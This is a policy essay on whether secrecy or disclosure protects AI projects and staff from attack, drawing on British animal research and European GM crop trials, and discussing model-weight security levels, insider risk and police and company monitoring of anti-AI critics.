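States have sabotaged concealed programmes before. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. Iran had built the site in secret, but that protection ended when an exile group exposed it in 2002.

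### Who would need to know about a secret project

People who attack infrastructure would not usually need to know that a project existed. A large data centre needs planning permission, a big electricity supply and hundreds of builders, so its neighbours know it is there whatever runs inside. Lubrano reports that the Meudon and Berlin attackers gave reasons concerning surveillance, war and energy, not a particular model, so hiding a new model would not have changed their minds. A project could gain some protection by renting space in an ordinary building and keeping its name off the door, but this would hide its location rather than its research.

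People who attack representatives need to know someone's name and have a reason to think that person is important. Altman was already the best-known person in AI, and the writings attributed to Moreno-Gama are about the race to build AI as a whole. Altman would have been just as well known if OpenAI had kept its latest model secret for another six months. Similar delays would not make other famous companies less well known either. An unusually alarming announcement might set off someone who was already close to violence, but none of the cases since November 2025 is a clear example of this.

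By contrast, extremists can't single out a start-up if nobody outside has heard of the project or its staff. The Mexican network targeted nanotechnology researchers, which suggests that academics in an unpopular field can become targets without being famous. Hiding who works on the project could therefore protect staff, but only until a leak, when they might face attention they hadn't prepared for.

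A personal grievance against a company requires some contact with it. The man who wanted a refund, for example, was a customer. A project that has not released a product has no customers to anger, but rejected job applicants and neighbours may still resent it.

Secrecy does not protect a project from insiders, who already know about it. No AI researcher is known to have planned or committed violence against their own laboratory, but an employee who believed that the work could kill everyone would have both a strong motive and access. Greater secrecy would also leave that person with fewer people to tell about their fears.

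Foreign governments come closest to needing specific knowledge of the project, because sabotage on the scale Hendrycks and his colleagues describe makes little sense without some idea of what is being built and where. They are also the best at getting that knowledge, since they can recruit employees, break into suppliers' computers and notice gaps in published research, as Georgy Flyorov did when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. A small company that hides a project from the public should not assume that it has also hidden it from foreign governments.

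A laboratory that emulates brains might gain the most from secrecy as a defence against individual attackers. It could be the only one of its kind, with a small staff and no need for a vast data centre. It could also attract both people who want to destroy an emulation because they consider it an abomination and people who want to free it. Nobody is known to have attacked such a laboratory, so its managers would have to judge the danger from cases in other fields.

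## Whether disclosure raises or lowers the threat

Developers have to announce most projects eventually, but nobody has measured whether an announcement makes an attack on an AI developer more or less likely. The best evidence comes from two older fields, animal research in Britain and trials of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. Scientists in both fields faced organised attacks for years, but the two groups disclosed very different things about their work.

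### How disclosure could change the risk

Disclosure can help an attacker by naming the people on a project or showing where they work. It can also create new attackers, if someone learns of the project and finds it intolerable. But it may calm people who suspected something worse than the truth, or who can accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair chance to oppose it.

| What disclosure does | Effect on the risk | What we would expect to see |
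|---|---|---|
| Tells attackers who works on the project | Raises it | Attackers choose people whose names are public |
| Tells attackers where and when the work happens | Raises it | Published sites suffer more attacks than similar unpublished ones |
| Gives people a new grievance | Raises it | Attacks follow announcements, especially alarming ones |
| Replaces rumour with facts | Lowers it | Projects that explain their work suffer fewer attacks than similar ones that hide it |
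| Gives critics a lawful way to object | Lowers it | Violence falls when hearings and courts are open to opponents, and rises when they close |
| Wins public trust | Lowers it | Bystanders turn against the attackers |

A project can be more open about its work and still reduce its risk of attack. The expected number of attacks is roughly m × q, where m is the number of people angry enough to attack and q is the chance that each of them finds a target and goes through with it. Disclosing names and locations mainly changes q, while the other four mechanisms mainly change m. To use invented figures, if explaining a project in public raised m by half, and removing staff addresses from the internet cut q by three-quarters, the project could expect about 38 per cent as many attacks as before (1.5 × 0.25). In practice, m and q aren't quite independent, since a company that seems evasive may make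 people angrier.

### Animal research in Britain during the years of silence

Extremists attacked British animal researchers throughout the 1980s and 1990s. Times Higher Education's *Why animal researchers are ending their silence* (2014) describes a 1990 car bomb that left the Bristol physiologist Max Headley with permanent tinnitus and injured a baby in a pushchair. Colin Blakemore, an Oxford neuroscientist who studied vision in kittens, received a parcel bomb, threats to kidnap his children and letters containing razor blades.

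Universities responded by refusing to confirm that their animal houses existed, and their press officers cut every mention of animals from announcements of medical discoveries. Charities kept quiet about the experiments their donors paid for.

The attacks continued despite the universities' silence. Extremists spent six years harassing people connected with a guinea pig farm in Staffordshire, and in 2004 they stole the body of an owner's relative from her grave. The farm closed the next year. In Oxford, a campaign against a new laboratory drove away the first building contractor, and arsonists burned a college boathouse. Silence did not protect people whom extremists had already identified, and it hid little from anyone who read the journals, because scientists put their names on their papers. There might, however, have been more attacks if universities had spoken openly.

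Secrecy may even have given opponents of animal experiments another grievance. Before the 1997 election the Labour Party promised a royal commission, an independent public inquiry, on animal experiments, but it never set one up. Hansard's *Draft Public Order Act 2023* (2025) records the MP Kerry McCarthy telling a parliamentary committee, from memory, that the life sciences industry had blocked the inquiry by arguing that transparency would put scientists at personal risk.

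The activist Barry Horne went on hunger strike later in 1997 to demand that the government keep this promise. He died in 2001 after further hunger strikes, which led to a "huge rise" in animal rights activity in his name, according to Understanding Animal Research's *The early history of animal rights extremism*. This fits the prediction about closing lawful routes, though not perfectly, because Horne had first demanded that the government stop supporting animal experiments within five years, and an inquiry might not have satisfied him.

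### Why the violence declined

British researchers are now much more open, and the violence has largely stopped. The violence began to decline before researchers became more open, so openness did not start the decline.

Police arrested 187 animal rights activists in the first ten months of 2004, compared with 98 in the same period of 2003, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2004). In 2005 Parliament created two offences, one for interfering with contracts in order to harm an animal research organisation and one for intimidating people connected with such an organisation (RUSI, *Combating animal rights extremism in the UK*). Most measures of harassment fell sharply that year, according to RUSI's *Containing animal rights extremism* and Outsourcing-Pharma's *New law halves UK animal extremist attacks* (2006).

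| Measure | 2004 | 2005 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of property damage | 177 | 85 | RUSI |
| "Home visits" to people involved in animal research | 179 | 50 | RUSI |
| Abusive or threatening letters and texts | 108 | 36 | Outsourcing-Pharma |
| Organisations that agreed to stop working with animal researchers | 113 | 103 | Outsourcing-Pharma |

In 2005, attackers still used eight incendiary devices and injured people in six attacks, and nearly as many companies gave in as before. The police may have deterred the less committed activists first. Between 2006 and 2009 the courts convicted many of the others, and by 2014 violent attacks had almost stopped. Speaking of Research's *UK Trends in Animal Rights Activism* (2011) counted eight illegal incidents in July to September of 2010 and 2011 combined, compared with an earlier average of 24 a quarter. It described the "massive crackdown"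 as probably a major reason for the decline.

Some of the violence moved abroad. Times Higher Education's *UK terror tourists hit Europe's animal labs* reported 55 violent actions in Sweden in one year, 21 in the Netherlands and 18 in Italy. Gordon Mills had worked in a national police unit during the crackdown. His doctoral thesis, *Assessing the challenge of policing animal rights extremism in the UK* (2012), found that the police had brought the extremism under control, but had displaced part of it to other countries and damaged the right to protest at home.

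Openness may still have helped a little. In early 2006 a 16-year-old, Laurie Pycroft, staged a one-man protest in Oxford in support of animal research. Students joined him for a rally that drew about three times as many people as an anti-vivisection march the same day, according to Tom Holder, one of the organisers. He believes these rallies helped persuade the government and police to take extremism seriously. But the main law had already passed, and the grave robbery had turned much of the public against the extremists without any help from universities.

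Openness was probably more a result of the decline in violence than a cause of it, because scientists could explain their work more safely once the people sending bombs were in prison. In August 2006 a research lobby group said that tougher laws, stronger policing and public approval had given scientists new confidence to speak out, as Pincock reported in *Research winning war with extremists, says group*.

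### The Concordat on Openness

In May 2014, British research organisations launched the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, a voluntary code. Signatories promise to be clear about when, how and why they use animals, tell the media and the public more, give people opportunities to learn about the research, and report their progress every year.

They were responding to a loss of support more than to violence. In 2012 the last commercial ferry company that carried laboratory animals to Britain stopped. When a minister asked transport companies to explain, they replied that they didn't see why they should defend animal research when hardly anyone else did. A poll that year found that support for using animals in medical research had fallen from 76 to 66 per cent in two years.

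*Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in the UK Annual Report 2025* (Hobson and Cruddace, 2025) shows how far openness has spread. The Concordat had 72 signatories in its first year and 129 by 2025. Every signatory now publishes a statement about its use or support of animal research. In the latest year, 57 let outside visitors into their animal facilities, and 49 published how severe their procedures actually were. Nineteen show pictures or videos of animals that experiments have visibly harmed.

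The report doesn't count attacks, threats or protests, so it can't show that the Concordat made anyone safer. Its data come from the signatories, and most of the data have not been audited by anyone outside. Hobson and Cruddace mention a "current rise in animal research activism", but they say it has not affected most signatories' work on openness. They suggest "fear of activism is not the barrier to openness that it once was". Lack of time and money is now a major obstacle, though some signatories asked for advice on what to say while activism is increasing.

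The government also thought the problem had not gone away. Since 12 February 2026, people who deliberately or recklessly disrupt life sciences sites in England and Wales have faced up to 12 months in prison. Magee and Newbrook (2026) welcome the change in *Life sciences designated key national infrastructure in England and Wales*, on behalf of the organisation that runs the Concordat. The minister who proposed the rule complained of disruption to supply chains rather than bombs. Hostile protest has therefore continued through more than a decade of openness, but without a return to the violence of the 1990s. This is decent evidence that explaining unpopular research does not by itself provoke violence, at least where the police have already dealt with the most dangerous people.

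Individual scientists who spoke to the media seem to have been safe too. By 2014 hundreds had told the Science Media Centre, which puts journalists in touch with experts, that they were willing to defend animal research. The centre followed up with those who spoke out, and none had become a target in recent years. They had volunteered when few attackers were left, so their experience is weaker evidence of how safe it would have been to speak in 1990.

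### Crop trials on public registers

GM crop researchers in the European Union had to disclose the locations of their trials, which are much more useful to an attacker. Directive 2001/18, the EU law on releasing GM organisms, requires governments to list these locations in public registers. Farmers who worry about pollen can use the registers to find nearby trials, but so can people who want to pull up the plants.

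By 2010, Marcel Kuntz, a French plant scientist, had listed more than 70 acts of vandalism against academic and government GM research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) adds that most of the targets were field tests of the plants' safety. In a few cases the attackers also damaged other property, or threatened or hurt people. Kuntz's list leaves out trials by private companies, so the total was probably higher.

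This is weaker support for the prediction about locations than it looks, because there is no proper comparison group. EU trials had to go on the register, so nobody can check whether hidden ones would have survived. Activists could also have found some of the fields by asking local people, and an open field is hard to guard even if few people know about it.

Researchers running a trial of GM grapevines at Colmar in France let a local committee that included opponents of GM crops guide the work, to test whether involving critics would help. In August 2010, 65 activists, including one winegrower, uprooted the vines anyway. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, a paper on the project, concludes that a small part of the public will always refuse such a dialogue. It also considers whether the activists wanted a kind of hearing that the committee had not given them. Either way, the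 committee could not speak for everyone willing to destroy the vines.

Over time, the attacks may have helped drive the research away. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* counts 1,687 notifications of EU field trials from 1991 to 2001 and 868 from 2002 to 2018, a fall from about 150 a year to about 50. The paper lists vandalism as one of several causes, along with unhelpful regulation. France has not had a GM field trial since 2013, and *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* says that French researchers and companies had to move trials to countries such as Britain and Argentina. In the Netherlands, fear of protests was enough to block trials, according to *The history of GM crops in Italy*.

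The Swiss government set up a protected field site where any research group could test GM plants without arranging its own security. The scientists could keep their work public because they no longer relied on hiding its location from attackers. The site's expected annual budget was €600,000, which is a lot for a small research group but affordable for a large AI company.

### Publishing what, where and by whom

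The two histories suggest that researchers can usually publish what they do more safely than exactly where they do it. British laboratories now describe their experiments in detail, and the old violence has not returned. GM researchers had to publish the locations of unprotected fields, and activists destroyed many of them. The comparison is imperfect because police had broken up the animal rights groups before laboratories became this open, and laboratories have walls and locks. GM activists also mostly wanted to destroy plants, which is easier and carries less risk than attacking a person.

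Disclosing locations also needs some care. Concordat signatories are well-known universities and companies, and many invite visitors, so their buildings are hardly secret. They can be this open because visitors come by appointment through a controlled entrance. A precise address is most dangerous for an unguarded place, such as a field or a family home.

The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology reached a similar compromise in March 2014. It advised researchers to explain the benefits of animal research to their local communities, but to limit the personal information that people could find about them. Kevin Kregel, who helped lead the work, said activists had turned to individuals because universities had improved their security. Protecting a building can make its staff more attractive targets, so a project that guards its offices should also consider protecting its staff's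 home addresses.

An AI developer can follow much the same rule. It can publish what a model does, how it tested the model and who is accountable for it, while leaving out the names of junior staff and where they live. A large data centre is more like a crop trial. Its neighbours have a right to know about it and would notice it anyway, so it needs guards rather than a secret address.

### Whether alarming talk about AI leads to violence

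The grievance mechanism is harder to test, and after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 people quickly used it to blame their opponents. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that "doomers", people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, should look at "what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* notes that some people replied that AI executives had given similar warnings. Altman suggested that a critical magazine profile had led to the attack, a claim Mother Jones (2026) called unsubstantiated.

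Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Fortune (2026) linked his remarks to executives' own predictions of job losses. But according to NonZero Newsletter, Lehane also criticised "the Doomers" for their "very, very negative and dark view of humanity".

Some of OpenAI's technical staff, including people who work on alignment, publicly disagreed with him. One, identified only as Wolfe in The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*, said the company should earn trust by being honest about risks and uncertainty and by supporting public oversight. In the same article, staff also objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and to suggesting that critics should not express their concerns.

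Safety groups condemned the attack. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI said his group existed to give people "a peaceful, democratic path to act on concerns about AI". Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, conceded more than most. He thought it wrong to blame the safety community, but he accepted that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and he wanted continuing efforts to prevent radicalisation.

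Some researchers put more of the blame on the industry's own promotion. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, criticises "AI evangelism", in which executives tell people that AI will change everything and that nobody can stop it. He says this can make vulnerable people desperate (The National, 2026). He also developed the argument about the accountability gap, according to which a company can reduce the danger by accepting regulation. He does not regard this as giving in to extremists. Mauro Lubrano, speaking at the same event, said that people harmed by technological progress have a right to help shape it, and that listening to their concerns could reduce extremism.

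*To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) combines the two explanations. Apocalyptic claims make people feel that someone must act now, while democratic decisions are slow and few people trust the institutions that make them. Abrams cites a survey by Anthropic in which only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. She advises politicians to respond to legitimate complaints, and police to look narrowly for signs of violent intent.

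None of these people has shown that words caused an attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's online posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. The document that police say they found on him does refer to human extinction, so he had probably come across the idea. But many people have heard the same warnings without hurting anyone, and his lawyer says he was having a mental health crisis at the time. The note at the Indianapolis councillor's house was about data centres, so fear of extinction can't explain that shooting. The argument about evangelism and accountability is also plausible but untested.

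In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the hacking ability that made it dangerous, three days before the attack on Altman's home. No published evidence connects the two events. Altman headed a different company, and the suspect had joined PauseAI's forum about two years earlier. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time, which leaves very little data for testing any theory about timing, including the theory that alarming announcements cause attacks.

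Campaigners who warn that AI could kill everyone usually propose a law or a protest, while a chief executive who gives the same warning often adds that his company will build the technology anyway, which leaves a frightened person with less to do. Gizmodo argues that the industry's early warnings were partly a sales tactic. If that is true, the industry has little credibility when it asks its critics to calm down.

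Developers should not respond by hiding real dangers. If a company's tests show that a model is dangerous, a reassuring announcement would mislead the people who need to prepare, and the company would lose their trust when they found out. The company can avoid dramatic language that the tests don't support and explain what it has done about the danger. It can also tell readers how to object or whom to contact, which matters more than the tone if Veilleux-Lepage is right.

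### Altman's family photograph

Hours after the attack on his home, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler. He wrote that he normally tried to keep his family private, but hoped the picture "might dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our house". He was relying on the idea that sympathy makes it harder for people to attack a home once they have seen who lives there.

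The photograph can't have told attackers much about where to find Altman. The suspect allegedly carried a list of names and home addresses of people in the AI industry, and Altman's house was now in the news. But the photograph did show a small child's face to the people he feared. The animal rights campaigns suggest that some extremists see a target's family as a way to put pressure on the target. Extremists threatened to kidnap Blakemore's children, and in 2006 the American neuroscientist Dario Ringach gave up research on primates after a campaign that included threats to his children.

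Nobody can say whether the picture deterred anyone. According to The Spectator, OpenAI says the shots fired near the house two nights later had nothing to do with Altman, so they may not be evidence that it failed. If no one attacks the house again, that won't show the picture worked, because most famous people's homes aren't attacked in any given year. An unknown engineer should not copy Altman, because the engineer's family would lose privacy that Altman's family had already largely lost.

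### What known targets can tell a secret project

Attackers can only choose targets they know about, so nearly every recorded attack involves a person or place that was already public. The record does not show how much danger publicity adds, because it rarely includes projects that stayed hidden and safe. Some targets could not have hidden. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University found at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres, and officials usually have to make such decisions in public.

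A well-known AI company is in roughly the same position as a British university in the 1990s. Hostile people already know what sort of work it does and suspect the worst, so it has rumours to correct. There are no rumours to correct about a project that nobody has heard of, so announcing it can only increase the risk from strangers in the short run.

However, the secret may leak before a delayed announcement. The project described earlier, with 50 insiders and one serious accident expected every two years, has a 39 per cent chance of losing its secret within six months. If a leak made an attack k times as likely as a planned announcement would, waiting six months would carry at most 0.39k times the risk of announcing now. Waiting is therefore safer over those six months if k is below about 2.6. The true threshold is higher, because a leak would usually come partway through the period and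 leave less time for an attack.

Nobody has estimated k. In 2013 an anti-vivisection group investigated Imperial College London undercover. Its video led to newspaper headlines about guillotined rats, and the college ordered a review that made 33 recommendations. Times Higher Education describes damage to the college's reputation but mentions no violence. Britain's most dangerous extremists were in prison or inactive by then, so the same exposure might have gone much worse ten years earlier.

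Animal research is the closest precedent for a laboratory that emulates brains, because its opponents also acted for subjects who could not speak for themselves. They wanted to know what researchers were doing to the animals, but for years universities would not admit to having any. Critics of an emulation laboratory would have the same complaint if it hid its work. A laboratory can show them its rules, its experiments and its welfare reviewers' reports without revealing where its staff live.

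## Protecting people and sites without treating critics as suspects

Secrecy about a project stops protecting anyone once an attacker learns of it, and many likely attackers already know enough to act. Guards, locks and keeping home addresses private still work after a leak, and they don't require a developer to hide a dangerous model from the public. They also protect against people whose grievances have nothing to do with the secret project. In April 2026, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a fake name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children because he believed the company had stolen his work. The Wall Street Journal found the case in police records.

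But security staff who look for attackers will mostly find critics, because there are far more of them.

### Judging threats by behaviour

Lubrano (2026, *A Silent Escalation*) recommends careful threat assessments that separate potential threats from actual and imminent ones. A company can base these on what a person does, such as threatening a named employee, looking for that employee's address, buying a weapon or testing a locked door, rather than on the person's opinions, which are a poor guide because so many people share them.

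Suppose that one adult in a million is planning to attack a data centre, and that 70 per cent of adults oppose having one nearby, roughly the share in a recent Gallup poll. Even if every attacker is an opponent, learning that someone opposes data centres raises the chance that they are planning an attack only from 1 in a million to about 1.4 in a million. A security team would use its time much better by looking into someone who threatens an engineer and then turns up at the engineer's office.

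When a threat seems credible, the company should tell the police and show them the evidence. Anthropic reported a user who had told its chatbot Claude that he owned a rifle and had the chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights", but it did not give the police the conversation. The man later said he had been joking, and police did not arrest him, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, since a company that stays silent could face heavy liability if someone gets hurt. He also expects that as AI companies become more hated, they will report too many people. Police can identify an unwarranted report only if they can read what the person wrote, so a company that reports a message should be ready to hand it over, but not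 the user's other conversations.

### Homes, offices and data centres

Companies are spending more to protect their executives. Equilar, which analyses company filings, found that 38.1 per cent of S&P 500 technology companies disclosed such spending in 2025, up from 26.8 per cent in 2021. According to The Wall Street Journal, Palantir's spending rose by 150 per cent in a year to nearly $3 million. Oracle's rose from $3 million to $5.6 million, most of it for security at Larry Ellison's home, and Salesforce spent about $4 million.

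These figures leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies in 2025. They also don't show how much of the increase is related to AI, because the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson frightened companies in many industries.

Most staff will never have a bodyguard, and cheaper measures suit them better. A company can keep junior employees' names off its website, help them remove their home addresses from public directories, and use an office address on every official form. It has to do this early, since nobody can withdraw an address once it has spread. AI companies increasingly discourage employees from wearing company logos in public. An employee who receives a threat needs one person at the company who will deal with the police, explain what is happening and, if necessary, find the family somewhere else to stay.

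The man who entered Anthropic's lobby in April followed closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. Training and regular tests can prevent this, while better locks don't. Anthropic tells its guards to calm people down and not to detain them, which is sensible when a visitor may be ill or may be trying to give a warning. The company has had round-the-clock security since 2024, but that security depends on guards who may feel badly treated. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay in September 2026, and that Anthropic advised its employees to work from home.

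For data centres, Lubrano recommends resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover, and redundancy, which ensures that no single loss stops everything. Adding a second power supply is straightforward, but duplicating model weights is riskier because each copy is another target for thieves. The choice is even harder for a laboratory that emulates brains, since its backup against arson might be a second copy of a person. The laboratory could keep one encrypted, inactive copy at another guarded site and tell its welfare reviewers that the copy exists.

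### RAND's security levels

Measures against arson don't stop hackers from stealing model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes five levels of security against theft, each of which includes the protections of the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover.

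| Level | What it should usually withstand | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and completely untargeted attacks | A hobbyist |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks that take moderate effort | A skilled criminal working alone |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A famous hacking group, a well-funded terrorist organisation or a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | An intelligence agency that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
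| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A powerful state that has made the project one of its main targets |

Some of the measures would also hinder a saboteur. At SL2, guards control entry to data centres and record visitors. SL3 adds frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices, and SL4 adds more guards and bans devices near the machines that hold the weights. But the levels measure only how well the weights are protected, so a company could reach SL4 without guarding its chief executive's home.

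Companies do not publish their security levels. *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights, estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some work on SL4. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3. Both estimates, though not audits, imply that a determined state could probably steal the weights.

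Work on the highest security level has continued since RAND's report. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and national security leaders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of a standard for protecting data centres against attackers with the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

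### Fewer insiders and fewer witnesses

SL3 is the first level that should stop insiders, and one of its main measures is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. This may also leave fewer people able to notice when something is wrong with a model, because the people who notice are the ones who work with it.

If each insider has an independent 2 per cent chance of spotting a particular hidden fault, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 98 per cent with 200 insiders and 33 per cent with 20. At the illustrative leak rate of 1 per cent per person per year, reducing the group from 200 to 20 lowers the risk of a deliberate leak within six months from 63 to 10 per cent, but the company will probably miss the fault.

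An AI lab can protect its model weights without greatly limiting who can test the model. Few jobs require copying the weights, so RAND recommends that staff access them only through software that makes copying difficult. Hundreds of people can then test the model even if only a handful can move the files.

Research ideas are harder to protect in this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. Anyone who understands such an idea can leak it in a short conversation. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means letting people know only what their own work requires. The two highest levels could also require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication.

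An engineer who sees only one component may miss a danger that comes from combining several, and may not be allowed to ask the colleague who would recognise it. A company can give a small safety team access to every compartment and let any employee contact that team without a manager's permission. But this again relies on a few people to catch every mistake, so outside reviewers become more important as the compartments get stricter.

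Insider security can also become a way to silence internal critics. A company can reasonably investigate an employee who copies unusual files at night, but it should want employees to complain if they think it is ignoring a safety problem, even if the complaint sounds disloyal.

### Police files on "anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where American police and federal agencies share intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, a growing number of these documents linked hostility toward AI to possible terrorism. Some used the label "anti-tech violent extremism", which does not appear in the department's or the FBI's public reports on domestic extremism.

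The label covered very different things. New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau discussed the trial of the alleged leader of a group that has extreme views about AI and is allegedly linked to several murders. Several fusion centres were following town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) reports that the documents listed monitoring a data centre as a suspicious activity. An arsonist might well watch a site before attacking it, but a journalist or a neighbour preparing an objection might watch it too. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and federal crimes.

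A Philadelphia fusion centre's bulletin of 4 December 2025 shows how police can mix useful warnings with useless ones. It described internet users who discussed taking explosives to data centres, and Facebook comments that called a proposed Amazon site a "potential target". Both deserved a closer look, especially a few weeks after the arson at Meudon. But The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) found that the bulletin's signs of increased danger included calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". The bulletin also cited a blog post that called for a "Butlerian Jihad", a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

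The centre had "medium confidence" in the threat and admitted it had no specific information about any plan. A police spokesman said such assessments were not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026). The newspaper could not independently verify the bulletin. If the bulletin is genuine, the disclaimer does little good, because an officer who relies on the list will treat a complaint about an electricity bill as an early sign of violence.

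The label could also have consequences beyond local policing. In a memorandum, President Trump told federal agencies to investigate political violence and to focus on groups tied to views such as "anti-capitalism". Many lawful opponents of AI companies hold views that could be called anti-capitalist.

### Anthropic's monitoring of protests

AI companies also collect their own intelligence. In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He relied on a job advertisement, a podcast interview with the company's security managers, and earlier newspaper reports.

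The advertisement was for an intelligence specialist to investigate "global threats", including "activism" alongside terrorism, crime and attacks by foreign states. In the podcast, a manager said that Samdesk, a risk-detection company, had given about an hour's warning that a protest would begin earlier than planned. This allowed Anthropic to send an executive to a hotel by another route and through a service entrance. Another manager wanted security work to become "predictive and preventative".

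Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. The closest thing to an answer is its statement to The Wall Street Journal two months earlier that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. It said it had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police.

Checking when a protest starts is ordinary security, and the hotel story doesn't show that Anthropic kept files on the protesters. Boguslaw's phrase "pre-crime" makes the system sound more developed than his evidence shows. But Anthropic treats activism as a kind of threat in its own advertisement, and it has not explained publicly who can become a "person of interest" or how someone gets off the list, so its critics can't tell whether attending a protest is enough to put them on it.

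Boguslaw also worries about a proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. The designation could give AI companies more access to government intelligence and more influence over which threats agencies investigate. It might help protect data centres from sabotage, but it would make a careless definition of "threat" more dangerous.

### Securitisation and the case for watching early

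Lubrano warns that securitisation, or treating a political disagreement as a security threat, can increase the danger it is supposed to prevent. Extremists tell potential recruits that lawful opposition is pointless because the authorities and the technology companies are on the same side. If police then investigate people for attending a planning meeting, the extremists seem to have been right. Lubrano wants the authorities to dismantle violent networks, but he also wants companies and politicians to engage with groups that call for regulation.

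There is a reasonable case for security teams to watch some people before they commit a crime, because waiting until someone throws a firebomb is too late. The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home had allegedly talked about killing executives months earlier. In December 2025 he also wrote on PauseAI's forum that "it's time to actually act".

That post looks more alarming now than it would have at the time, because a campaigner could use the same words to ask people to call their representatives. The remark about killing executives was a much better reason to look further. Early monitoring is easiest to defend when it begins with a sign of violence, focuses on one person and stops if nothing more turns up. Monitoring a whole movement would produce thousands of ambiguous remarks and might hide the important one.

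### How PauseAI and Stop AI responded to violence

Campaign groups may hear about a dangerous person before a company does. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, describes how two groups dealt with this problem. PauseAI campaigns only by lawful means and forbids violence. Holly Elmore, who runs its separate American organisation, said it vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages. She also expelled two members who wanted to break the law through civil disobedience, and in 2024 they founded Stop AI.

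In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, was threatening to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and had then disappeared. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

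Both groups condemned the attack on Altman's home and said the suspect had never been a member. According to Stop AI, he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after receiving a firm "yes".

The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but it may also have sent the man somewhere with nobody to argue with him. A group can't do much about an odd question from a stranger. If someone makes a specific threat, the group should ban that person and contact the police. Members will be more willing to report threats if they trust the police not to open files on everyone else.

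Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who blames talk of existential risk for radicalising the suspect, thinks the groups bear more responsibility than this. Lubrano told Goldman that nobody should hold the groups responsible for an attack simply because they exist. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that nonviolent campaigns "give people something other than violence to do". Nobody has measured whether these groups prevent more violence than they inspire, but expelling people who advocate violence is good evidence that a group opposes it.

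### Telling protection from suppression

An outsider can examine how a company or police force treats people who have threatened nobody.

| Question | Suggests protection | Suggests suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it open a file on someone? | A threat, an attempted break-in or unwanted visits to an employee's home | A critical post, membership of a group or attendance at a meeting |
| What does it record about a lawful protest? | Time, place and likely size | Names and photographs of the people there |
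| What does it tell the police? | What the person said or did, with the evidence | That a campaign is "extremist" |
| How does it describe a peaceful sit-in that breaks the law? | As trespass | As terrorism |
| What happens to a file if nothing more occurs? | It deletes the file after a fixed period | It keeps the file indefinitely |
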